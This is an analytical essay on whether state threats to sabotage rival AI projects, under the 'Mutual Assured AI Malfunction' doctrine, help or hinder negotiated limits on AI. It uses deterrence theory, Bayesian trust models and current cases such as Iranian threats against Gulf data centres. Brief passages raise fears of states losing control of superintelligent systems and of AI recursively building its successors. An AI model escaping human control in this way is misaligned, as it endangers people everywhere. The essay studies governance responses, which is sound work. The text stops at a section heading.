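# Do threats to sabotage AI projects help or hinder negotiated limits on AI?

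## The threats, the limits and the dispute between the two views

A sabotage threat is a state's declared or understood readiness to disrupt a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project by covert, cyber or physical means. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that such threats will come to govern relations between the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. They expect that a government that saw a rival getting close to building superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than wait for the result. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and no such system exists yet.

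Many of their critics accept that a government might do this, but disagree about the effect on diplomacy. Negotiated limits are formal or informal restrictions on AI development that each side accepts in return for the other's restraint. One camp thinks a credible threat of sabotage pushes governments towards such limits, while the other thinks it makes them impossible to negotiate.

### Why a government might fear a rival's superintelligence

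The plainer fear is that one government will dominate the others. AI that can do AI research might speed up its own improvement, turning a small lead into one nobody can close, and the government holding that lead could surpass every other in weapons, espionage and economic output. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Officials in Beijing have a similar worry. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, noted that China's state security minister had just written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Present systems already give these fears some basis. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos, a model from the American company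 Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An intelligence service with such a tool would have a large advantage over an adversary without one, even if the tool fell well short of superintelligence.

Governments may also fear that a rival will lose control of a superintelligent system. Unlike a failed atomic bomb programme, which would relieve the rival's neighbours, a superintelligent system that its developers cannot control could kill people in other countries. A government can therefore want to stop the project whether it expects the rival to succeed or to fail.

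Some informed critics dispute the premise about domination. One is Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. He argues that the first country to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that it would sometimes fail to do so. If he is right, and if the point carries over to stronger systems, the reason for sabotage weakens. However, leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and Trump's remark suggests that he believes the stronger version of the premise.

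### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on these two fears. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the bid.

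The argument is that the most advanced AI depends on very large data centres, which are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage. Rivals who see such a project heading for superintelligence have a reason to stop it. The project's own government expects to lose its investment, and perhaps start a war, if it presses on, so it holds back. MAIM differs from MAD in that a nuclear deterrent works by threatening to punish an attack after it has happened, whereas sabotage has to come before the AI project delivers anything.

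Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses as a ladder of escalation. The first step is espionage, since a government must first know what its rival is doing. Next come covert sabotage, which the saboteur can deny, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure that supplies them. The steps give both sides time, because a government that meets resistance early can back down before anyone launches a physical attack.

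That only works if milder forms of sabotage remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats deterrence as a serious alternative to an AI race, raises the possibility that better security and surveillance will make frontier projects very resistant to hacking and infiltration. Only the threat of ballistic attack would then remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. The situation resembles a Cold War image that Kluth recalls in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, because both would burn, but either can raise the risk of an accident until the other gives way.

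It is not entirely clear how far MAIM describes the present and how far it is a proposal. The main text of *Superintelligence Strategy* presents it as the default condition that great powers are already in, but the paper's questions and answers call it a dynamic that "may soon exist". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the same week, describes it as an expected future default. The wording matters because an existing default needs no action, while a future regime has to be built. The article also argues that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilizing project will provoke retaliation, and that it should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of adversaries' programmes. The paper denies that it advocates attacks on other countries' AI facilities. These positions are compatible, since a threat that works is never carried out,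 but a foreign ministry could reasonably read the two texts together as a threat.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as one of several possible futures. According to the paper, such a regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Stokes gives a reason to doubt that the visibility would be sufficient. The arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, in which case nobody could say when the threat should take effect.

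The most important claim for diplomacy in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states able to sabotage one another's AI projects have the leverage to demand inspections. The paper argues that deterrence can lead to cooperation in this way, and it objects to a moratorium on AI development that nobody can enforce.

### Deterrence, compellence, assurance and verification

Four terms from nuclear strategy recur in this dispute, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 includes an example of each.

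Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a rival from doing something it has not yet done. President Kennedy, for example, announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States and retaliate in full. To comply, the Soviet Union only had to refrain from launching the missiles.

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make a rival stop or undo something, or start doing something. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove missiles already on the island, and backed the demand with a naval blockade and preparations for an invasion. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, because a government that gives in to a deterrent threat can claim it never meant to act, while one that gives in to a compellent threat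 has to back down publicly.

Assurance is a promise, believed by the target, that it will not be harmed if it complies. Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba once the missiles were gone. Without some such promise, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would have had less to gain by removing the weapons that protected his ally.

Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. At the end of the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of the Soviet ships carrying them home.

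A threat to sabotage AI projects can involve both deterrence and compellence. A warning against building superintelligence in the future is deterrence. But companies are already training ever more capable systems, and a demand that they halt a training run or open a data centre to inspectors is compellence. Because AI development has no obvious starting point, a government may intend a threat as deterrence while its target takes it as compellence.

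### What "limits" could mean

The limits under discussion range from modest to drastic, and some need much more checking than others. At the modest end, governments could agree to notify each other of serious AI incidents, much as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, lists some stronger measures, including joint early warning of AI-driven cyber and biological threats, third-party audits before a company releases a frontier model, and strict containment rules for models that improve themselves. It also notes that China and the United States have already agreed to keep nuclear command under human authority.

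A cap on training would go further. It could limit the computing power a developer may use to train one system, and each side would want to see the other's data centres, or at least their chips and electricity use, before believing that the other was complying. The strictest limit would be a halt. The Persuasion essay calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence, on the ground that no technical method exists for keeping humans in control of it.

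A threat of sabotage could plausibly help with one kind of limit and hurt another. A government is unlikely to notify a rival of a data-centre failure if it suspects that the rival caused it or would learn from the notice how to cause another. The argument that threats give leverage looks better for a cap or a halt, because a government gives up a great deal by accepting either and will want a strong reason.

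### The two views

Those who favour the threat argue that promises alone are too weak to sustain an AI agreement. No authority stands above states to enforce one, and a government that suspects cheating will be tempted to cheat as well, because a lead of a few months may matter enormously. Before a deal, the prospect of sabotage provides leverage by making a solo bid for superintelligence look unattractive, so that inspected limits become the better option. After a deal, it makes the limits enforceable without relying on trust, because each side can disrupt a secret breakout by the other. Neither effect requires anyone to carry out the sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the threat alone could lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative development.

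The opposing case grants that fear can make a government cautious, and then looks at what else the fear does. It relies on four paths:

- Hostility: a threat that one side means defensively looks aggressive to the other, which answers in kind.
- Secrecy: a government that expects sabotage hides, disperses and fortifies its projects, and inspectors can then verify less.
- Interested agencies: military and intelligence bodies, and the companies that supply them, acquire budgets and authority that depend on the threat continuing.
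- Hardliners: foreign threats strengthen the officials in the targeted state who favour confrontation over accommodation, and who will oppose a deal.

A mild example of the first path came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. He was proposing trade controls, and the coverage did not mention sabotage. Even so, the Los Angeles Times reported that China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These statements show how Beijing describes American motives more than how it would act under an actual threat, but they do suggest that it would be suspicious of a threat to destroy Chinese data centres.

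A rough inequality, which belongs to neither camp, helps to locate the disagreement. Let *V* be the value that a government places on reaching superintelligence first, *C* its loss if rivals sabotage the attempt, *p* the probability that they succeed, and *L* the value that it places on living under agreed limits. The government prefers limits when

*L* > (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*.

Take invented figures of *V* = 100, *C* = 40 and *L* = 50. If sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of success, the race is worth 80 − 8 = 72, more than limits, and the government races. On the leverage argument, raising that chance to 60 per cent cuts the value of the race to 40 − 24 = 16, so the government prefers limits. Critics reply that the threat changes other quantities as well as *p*. Suppose the government moves its projects underground, which lowers the chance of success to 40 per cent. Suppose also that its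 distrust of the rival, whose inspectors might be choosing targets, cuts the value of limits to 30. The race is now worth 60 − 16 = 44, and the government races. Neither argument establishes how large these changes would be, so the dispute needs evidence.

### Capability, threat and attack

People use "sabotage threat" for three separate things, which makes some of the evidence easy to misread. The first is a capability, meaning what a state could do, which it may keep secret. A secret way into a rival's network does not deter the rival, but disclosing it invites the rival to close it. The second is a declared threat, a public statement that the state will act under certain conditions. The third is an attack, which can come without any announcement. The malicious software Stuxnet, for example, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010, and no government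 has officially claimed it.

Governments have publicly threatened AI facilities, and the clearest case is Iran. On 3 April 2026 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video in which a military spokesman promised "complete and utter annihilation" of technology infrastructure in the region that has American shareholders. According to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the video singled out Stargate, a site under construction for the American company OpenAI and its partners, and made the threat conditional on American strikes against Iranian power plants. Iran renewed the threat against Gulf data centres in October, according to Express News' Urdu-language report *جنگ دوبارہ چھڑی تو خلیج میں امریکی ڈیٹا سینٹرز* (2026). On 30 November, Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's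 Supreme National Security Council, had repeated the threat in a CNN interview, again on condition that the United States attacked first.

These are official threats to destroy a rival's AI infrastructure, but they differ from MAIM because Tehran wants to deter air strikes and has picked data centres because they are expensive. Rezaei spoke of causing the "greatest economic crisis of the century", though Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that he gave no evidence that Iran could do it. An Iranian media commentary, the Young Journalists Club's *تهدید مراکز هوش مصنوعی آمریکا*, comes closest to MAIM's reasoning by arguing that damage to these sites would set the United States back in its AI contest with China. But this is a commentator's opinion about the benefits of an attack, and Iran's government has not offered to spare the sites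 if American companies slow down.

The Gulf case also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a threat from the effect of an attack. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September the United Arab Emirates was replacing its single ten-square-mile AI campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites. This could be the dispersal that goes with the secrecy path, but planners in Abu Dhabi may have been responding to Iranian missiles more than to the video. Iran had already fired missiles and drones during that year's war, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions Iranian missile strikes on Amazon's cloud data centres.

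Neither the United States nor China, the parties that matter most to the theory, is known to have officially threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects. Published sources are incomplete, though, and a warning passed through diplomats or intelligence officers might never appear in them. Outside government, Stokes recommends in a CNAS report that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report discusses cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. CNAS does not speak for the US government, and an exercise is far short of an ultimatum, but TechRadar's headline on the report began "Bomb Chinese data centers". A reader in Beijing who saw the proposal in that form could take it for a sign of official intentions. That impression is relevant because the definition of a sabotage threat used here includes a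 readiness that is merely understood.

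## How a defensive threat can start a spiral of hostility

If Chinese officials believed that an American sabotage plan was government policy, they would still have to work out why Washington would adopt it. Washington might be afraid of what China would do with superintelligence, or it might want to keep China weak. Either motive could lead to the same threat, but each calls for a different reply. A limit on AI with inspections could satisfy the United States if it were afraid, but if it wanted to dominate China, it would probably use the inspections to look for its next advantage.

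### The security dilemma

Political scientists have studied this problem since John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950. When a state arms itself for protection, it makes its neighbours less safe, whatever its intentions. They arm as well, and the first state may end up no safer than before. Even two states that want only to be safe can turn against each other, because each knows its own motives but has to guess at the other's.

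Robert Jervis held that the security dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may come close to meeting both conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They also report disagreement over whether AI will favour attackers. Some analysts expect it to help states locate an adversary's submarines or invent biological weapons, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

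An intelligence service that breaks into a rival's network to watch an AI project may also be able to damage the project from there, and a target that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. Espionage, the lowest step on MAIM's escalation ladder, can therefore look like preparation for the higher steps.

### Jervis's two models

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two opposite accounts of how governments misjudge threats and concessions. According to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the spiral model starts with a state that punishes or threatens another, believing this will improve the other's behaviour. The target instead becomes angry or frightened, and it widens its aims or grows readier to fight for them. The threatening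 state concludes that it was too mild and threatens again. This cycle can bring two states with only minor differences to the edge of war, when conciliation would have served them better.

In the deterrence model, threats are safer than concessions. The original mistake is to make concessions to an aggressor in the hope of satisfying it. The aggressor infers that pressure works and demands more. When the conceding state finally decides to stand firm, the aggressor does not believe the warning and goes too far.

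The usual example of the spiral model is the outbreak of the First World War, and the usual example of the deterrence model is the appeasement of Hitler. But some historians hold that Germany wanted to expand and provoked the 1914 war on purpose. Glaser (1992) replies in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that this would refute the spiral model only if Germany's interest in war did not come from insecurity. His point also applies to present-day rivals. A frightened state and a greedy one may act in much the same way, so an observer cannot tell which model fits from hostile behaviour alone.

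The MIT notes suggest some conditions for deciding whether to stand firm, and these point in opposite directions for AI. One is whether the disputed resource is cumulative, so that a state which obtains some of it can more easily take the rest. If AI that improves itself gives its owner a growing lead, it is highly cumulative, and tolerating a rival's progress is dangerous, which favours threats. Another condition is whether the target regards its own claims as legitimate, since standing firm against a state that does is more likely to backfire. Beijing presumably sees nothing illegitimate in training AI models on Chinese territory, and Washington would feel the same about its own companies.

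Jervis's spiral depends on a mistake, but a spiral can also start without one. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a spiral that comes purely from the security dilemma, in which a state knows that its precautions will frighten others but takes them because it sees no other way to be safe. In the other two types, a state wrongly believes that others usually give in to threats, or fails to see that its rival fears it. Van Evera's example of the last mistake is the Korean War in 1950, when the United States did not understand that China considered it vital to keep American forces far from its border at the Yalu River.

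A sabotage threat could go wrong in any of these ways. The hardest spiral to escape is one in which neither side has made a mistake. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, a government might threaten sabotage knowing how hostile the reply would be, and it might be right that it had no better option. Hotlines and frank conversations would do little to resolve that conflict, but an agreement that removed the danger would resolve it.

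### When a military policy signals greed

Glaser refines Jervis's models, which he says leave out some kinds of adversary. He separates whether a state is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, from whether it is insecure. The spiral model deals with a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model with one that is greedy but secure. Glaser thinks the most important omission is a state that is both greedy and insecure. Such a state might take a concession as weakness but also become more dangerous when threatened, so neither pure toughness nor pure conciliation would suit it well. Many Americans probably see China this way, and many Chinese officials probably see the United States this way.

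He also considers what a state's military policy reveals about its motives. If a state cannot protect itself without offensive forces, having them is weak evidence of greed, because a security seeker in the same position would build them too. Offensive forces that the state did not need for protection are stronger evidence, but not proof, since a government might build them as a bargaining chip for arms control or because its domestic politics favoured them.

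For AI, this suggests that the grounds for a sabotage threat matter a great deal. Fear alone could lead a state to threaten to disrupt AI systems that were designing their successors without human supervision, because a loss of control might harm everyone. A threat to disrupt any foreign model that outperformed the state's own is much harder to explain by fear, and the target would have reason to see ambition in it.

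Insecurity can damage diplomacy even if the target's view of the threatener's motives does not change. Glaser notes that insecure states become less willing to compromise in political disputes, adopt more confrontational tactics in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war. As an exception, he allows that a state trying to compel its adversary might deliberately make it less secure and then offer to ease the pressure in return for compliance. MAIM's proponents hope for this kind of leverage, which works only if the adversary believes the offer.

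### Trust as a belief about the other side

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who applied game theory to these questions, treated trust as a belief about the other state's type. A state trusts a rival if it thinks the rival is likely to be a security seeker that would return cooperation instead of exploiting it. A threat damages trust only to the extent that it lowers that estimate, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change.

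Let *p* be the target's belief that the threatening state is a security seeker. Let *a* be the chance that a security seeker would make this threat, and *b* the chance that an expansionist would. Once the target has heard the threat, its belief becomes

*p′* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The denominator is the total chance of hearing the threat, and the numerator is the part of that chance that comes from security seekers.

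In an invented example, the target starts with *p* = 0.6 and thinks that a security seeker would make such a threat 30 per cent of the time and an expansionist 90 per cent of the time. Then *p′* = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18/0.54 ≈ 0.33. If the target instead thinks that both types would make the threat 90 per cent of the time, *p′* = 0.54/0.90 = 0.6, so its belief does not change. If the target will sign an agreement only when its belief is at least 0.5, the threat blocks the agreement in the first case but not in the second.

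| Trust before (*p*) | Security seeker makes the threat (*a*) | Expansionist makes the threat (*b*) | Trust after (*p′*) | Enough for an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | No, with or without the threat |

The damage depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If trust starts at 0.6, it survives as long as *a* is at least two-thirds of *b*, however alarming the threat sounds. Trust that starts high can survive even a suspicious threat, while governments with very little trust had no agreement to lose. The deterrence model amounts to an extreme case of high initial trust. Glaser notes that it assumes an adversary who already understands that the defender is not greedy. That puts *p* close to 1, where no threat can do much harm.

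Restraint is informative under the same conditions as a threat. With *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9, the target's trust in a state that could have made the threat but did not would rise to about 0.91. If every state would have made the threat, the target learns nothing about motives from restraint either.

This helps the case for MAIM more than its critics usually admit. If sabotage is the default, as Hendrycks and colleagues hold, every capable government is prepared to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, whatever its own aims, and both *a* and *b* are close to 1. A Chinese official who thinks any American president would threaten sabotage therefore learns very little about the current president from his threat.

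However, *a* and *b* are the target's estimates, so the threatener cannot set them. Even if an American strategist is certain that every sensible government would threaten sabotage, *p′* does not change unless officials in Beijing think so too.

### How the spiral continues

The formula also shows how a spiral can outlast the threat that began it. The target might react by fortifying its data centres, and the threatener, which also began with a trust of 0.6, then has to interpret this. If it assumes that 30 per cent of security seekers would fortify, against 80 per cent of expansionists, its trust falls to 0.36. But the 30 per cent figure describes security seekers that have not been threatened, so using it here ignores the effect of the threat. If 80 per cent of security seekers would fortify after receiving a threat, the fortification is no evidence about the target's motives, and trust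 should stay at 0.6.

According to the MIT notes, governments tend to believe that circumstances forced them to act aggressively and to assume that their rival knows this, so they see the rival's reaction as unprovoked malice.

MAIM's defenders come close to the same mistake. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider a rival that hardens its AI projects against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, even after milder steps against it. They write that other states would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". The refusal to talk is some evidence of bad intentions, beyond the hardening itself. But the confirmation is a good deal weaker than they suggest, because a state that only wanted security might also harden its projects and refuse to talk if it had already suffered sabotage and suspected foreign inspectors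 of choosing targets for the next round.

### The hair-trigger objection and the reply

The best-known objection to MAIM's stability came from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published in the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that nobody would know when a rival's project had reached the critical moment. Each side would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", misperceptions would multiply, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

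A state that does not know when its rival's AI project will succeed has reason to sabotage it early. The rival can anticipate this, so it has reason to speed up or strike first. Mutual assured destruction was more stable because neither superpower gained by striking first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike the foundation of the system. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack, so the threat may encourage states to move faster. He prefers mutual restraint, including a formal pledge not to attack.

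Like Stokes, Mazarr doubts that there will be a clear moment to act on. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but deny that it counts against MAIM. They argue that bad intelligence, sudden advances and premature attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence. They think that rational states without cooperative arrangements would end up escalating with or without a written doctrine. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. On their account, MAIM uses graduated steps, talks about which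 activities would provoke a response and, eventually, verification to bring some order to this existing impulse.

They also answer the point about thresholds. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that begins, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no adversary has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

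One of the RAND critics has since co-written a paper that partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the danger on an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their diagnosis is similar to Hendrycks and Khoja's, but their remedy is to make the AI industry more resilient.

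### Does declaring the threat add hostility?

Judging the reply requires comparing a race in which governments declare sabotage threats with one in which they do not, because a threat could worsen a race that is already dangerous.

The reply would be strongest if everyone already expected sabotage, since a declaration would then reveal almost nothing. That does not seem to be the case yet. Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing appears to expect a sudden, decisive moment. He cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as the quality of the best models. Rendall and colleagues add that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that the American government has loosened its controls on advanced chips more than once, which it would be unlikely to do if it were certain that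 it was in such a race. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes. Until it does, a foreign government could reasonably think that many security seekers would not threaten to destroy data centres, so *a* would be well below *b*.

A declaration might also speed up the race. A government that threatens sabotage signals that it considers superintelligence both reachable and decisive. Rendall and colleagues warn that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. An explicit American threat would make that story more persuasive. The reply treats the race as independent of the threat, which it probably is not.

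The kind of threat also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare disruptions, even when little is at stake. This is plausible, and it suggests that Beijing already assumes the United States is quietly making such preparations and would learn little from hearing of them. Beijing would learn more from an open doctrine that includes physical attacks, because few governments have announced anything like it towards a nuclear-armed rival's civilian industry.

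Even an open threat could do less harm if it were narrow. Suppose the target thinks a security seeker would be 70 per cent likely to threaten sabotage over fully autonomous AI research, but only 50 per cent likely to threaten it over a general lead in AI, while an expansionist would be 90 per cent likely to make either threat. Starting from 0.6, trust falls to 0.54 after the narrow threat and to 0.45 after the broad one. These figures are also invented, but they show that the wording could decide whether an agreement survives. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains both kinds of wording. Hendrycks and Khoja point to its emphasis on autonomous research, but it also says, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities. That is a broad threat, because one side of any competition may well end up with a large disadvantage.

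The reply is also hard to reconcile with the effects Hendrycks and Khoja want declared threats to have. They want these threats to shape a rival's view of the risks, steer it towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection, all of which require the rival to learn something from the declaration. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the rival would learn where the line is and how firmly the threatener means to defend it, but nothing new about the threatener's motives. This is possible if security seekers and expansionists would draw the same line, which becomes less likely as the line moves from runaway AI research towards ordinary commercial progress.

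The reply is more convincing when a declared threat is compared with a secret one. If a government is already prepared to sabotage its rival and would do so, keeping quiet does not make the rival safer, because the rival then learns of the danger only when it is attacked. Declaring the threshold for an attack at least lets the rival avoid crossing it, and could make a hasty attack slightly less likely. Critics who compare a declared threat with no threat at all overlook this.

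So the answer depends partly on whether the governments would sabotage each other's projects anyway. If they would, a narrow public threshold is probably better than a secret one. If they are still undecided, which fits Mazarr's description, a declaration would create some of the hostility it is meant only to manage, and a broad one would create more. Nobody has measured how officials in Beijing or Washington would interpret such a threat, so the size of the effect is a guess.

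## How a credible threat can bring a rival to the table

A threat of sabotage can make a rival trust a government less and still make an agreement more likely, as long as it reduces the appeal of refusing more than the appeal of signing. Negotiators compare an offer with what will happen if the talks fail. A government that refuses to sign limits on AI goes on racing, and a believable threat makes racing less attractive even if the offer stays the same.

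### A model of the choice

The earlier inequality compares racing to living under agreed limits. A shorter version leaves out the extra loss from an attack and assumes a sabotaged project is worth nothing.

Suppose that a rival government values an open, undisturbed race at *V* = 100. The unit is arbitrary, and the figure averages over everything such a race might bring, including the chances of coming second and of losing control of the system. The government values an agreement at *A* = 60, which covers the AI it may still build and the safety it gains from the other side's restraint. Finally, *s* is the chance that sabotage stops its project. The government signs if

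*A* ≥ (1 − *s*)*V*.

With no threat, *s* is 0, the race is worth 100, and the government refuses to sign. If *s* rises to 0.5, the race is worth 50 and the government signs. The threshold is *s* = 1 − *A*/*V* = 0.4. A better offer lowers it, so if the agreement were worth 80, the threshold would be 0.2.

The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a threat may not deter because a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. In the model this means the offer is worth nothing (*A* = 0), and a government would indeed refuse it unless sabotage were certain to succeed. The leverage argument can answer this objection only if the agreement leaves the rival something worth having, and much of that has to come from limits that the threatening state accepts for itself.

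The model assumes that making the threat has no downside, that an attack would not start a war, and that *A* stays the same after the threat, although a frightened government may value an agreement less. The rival can only sign or race in the open, when in practice it might hide its projects. The model also assumes that sabotage would stop once the rival signed. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs a believable promise of restraint as well as a believable threat.

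### The "organic pathway"

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". The process they describe starts without a treaty, with espionage, warnings and graduated sabotage. Later, verification gradually supplements espionage and sabotage, through checks on where AI chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

They give two reasons to expect governments to follow this path. First, both sides are better off with mutual visibility and leverage than in an all-out race that each treats as a national emergency. Second, governments will not hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and the danger of sabotage gives them one.

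The second reason is stronger. Few governments would admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable industry out of goodwill. But a government that fears an attack based on bad intelligence has a motive to prove that its project is harmless, and it gains more from doing so the more harmless the project is. Inspections would then raise *A* as well as satisfy the other side.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also relies on threats leading to inspections, which is harder to explain. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that this reasoning is circular. A government can only threaten to punish what it can detect, so if it needs inspections to detect the forbidden activity, it cannot use that threat to get them. It could threaten other assets instead, but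 Abecassis thinks that states would resist such blackmail, and that nobody could trust the resulting transparency without very close scrutiny.

The problem is not entirely circular, because espionage gives a government a partial view, which may be enough for it to demand a better one. A government could also threaten to act if the rival refuses inspection, since a refusal is easy to see. But such a threat covers every large project, including harmless ones, and broad threats damage trust the most. Abecassis prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe.

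### A threat inside an agreement

Abecassis has also helped to draft a treaty that sets its limit there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover systems that companies have already built. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

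The draft uses the threat of sabotage to enforce limits that the parties have already accepted. Article XII provides for "Protective Actions", and the overview of the draft lists disrupting superintelligence projects "if needed" after export controls, sanctions and visa bans.

Before a deal, one government decides alone what it will not tolerate and pressures its rival to stop something, which is compellence. Under a treaty, both have agreed on the line and a party that stays below it has nothing to undo, so the threat is deterrence. A figure such as 10²⁴ also leaves less room for misunderstanding than a phrase such as "destabilizing project". Accepting the clause is mildly reassuring about a state's motives, because a government that planned to cheat would have more reason to reject it.

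Inspections also make the same capacity for sabotage more useful. Suppose an attack on a secret project would succeed 60 per cent of the time once the project had been found. If intelligence services alone would find it half the time, *s* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, cheating is worth 70, and a government that values the agreement at 60 will cheat. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 90 per cent, *s* is 0.54, cheating is worth 46, and the government will comply. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Hendrycks and Khoja treat deterrence and verification as parts of one system. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them.

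The clause is most believable against a third country. The draft's Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and if one of them cheated, the other would have to decide whether to sabotage a nuclear-armed power. It would face the same choice under MAIM, but with worse information and a less clear red line.

An enforcement clause also doesn't explain why any government would sign. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MAIM's proponents expect the earlier threat to create it, but a treaty this strict would require a high *s*, because the less a government values the agreement, the higher *s* has to be before it signs.

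### Games in which both sides choose

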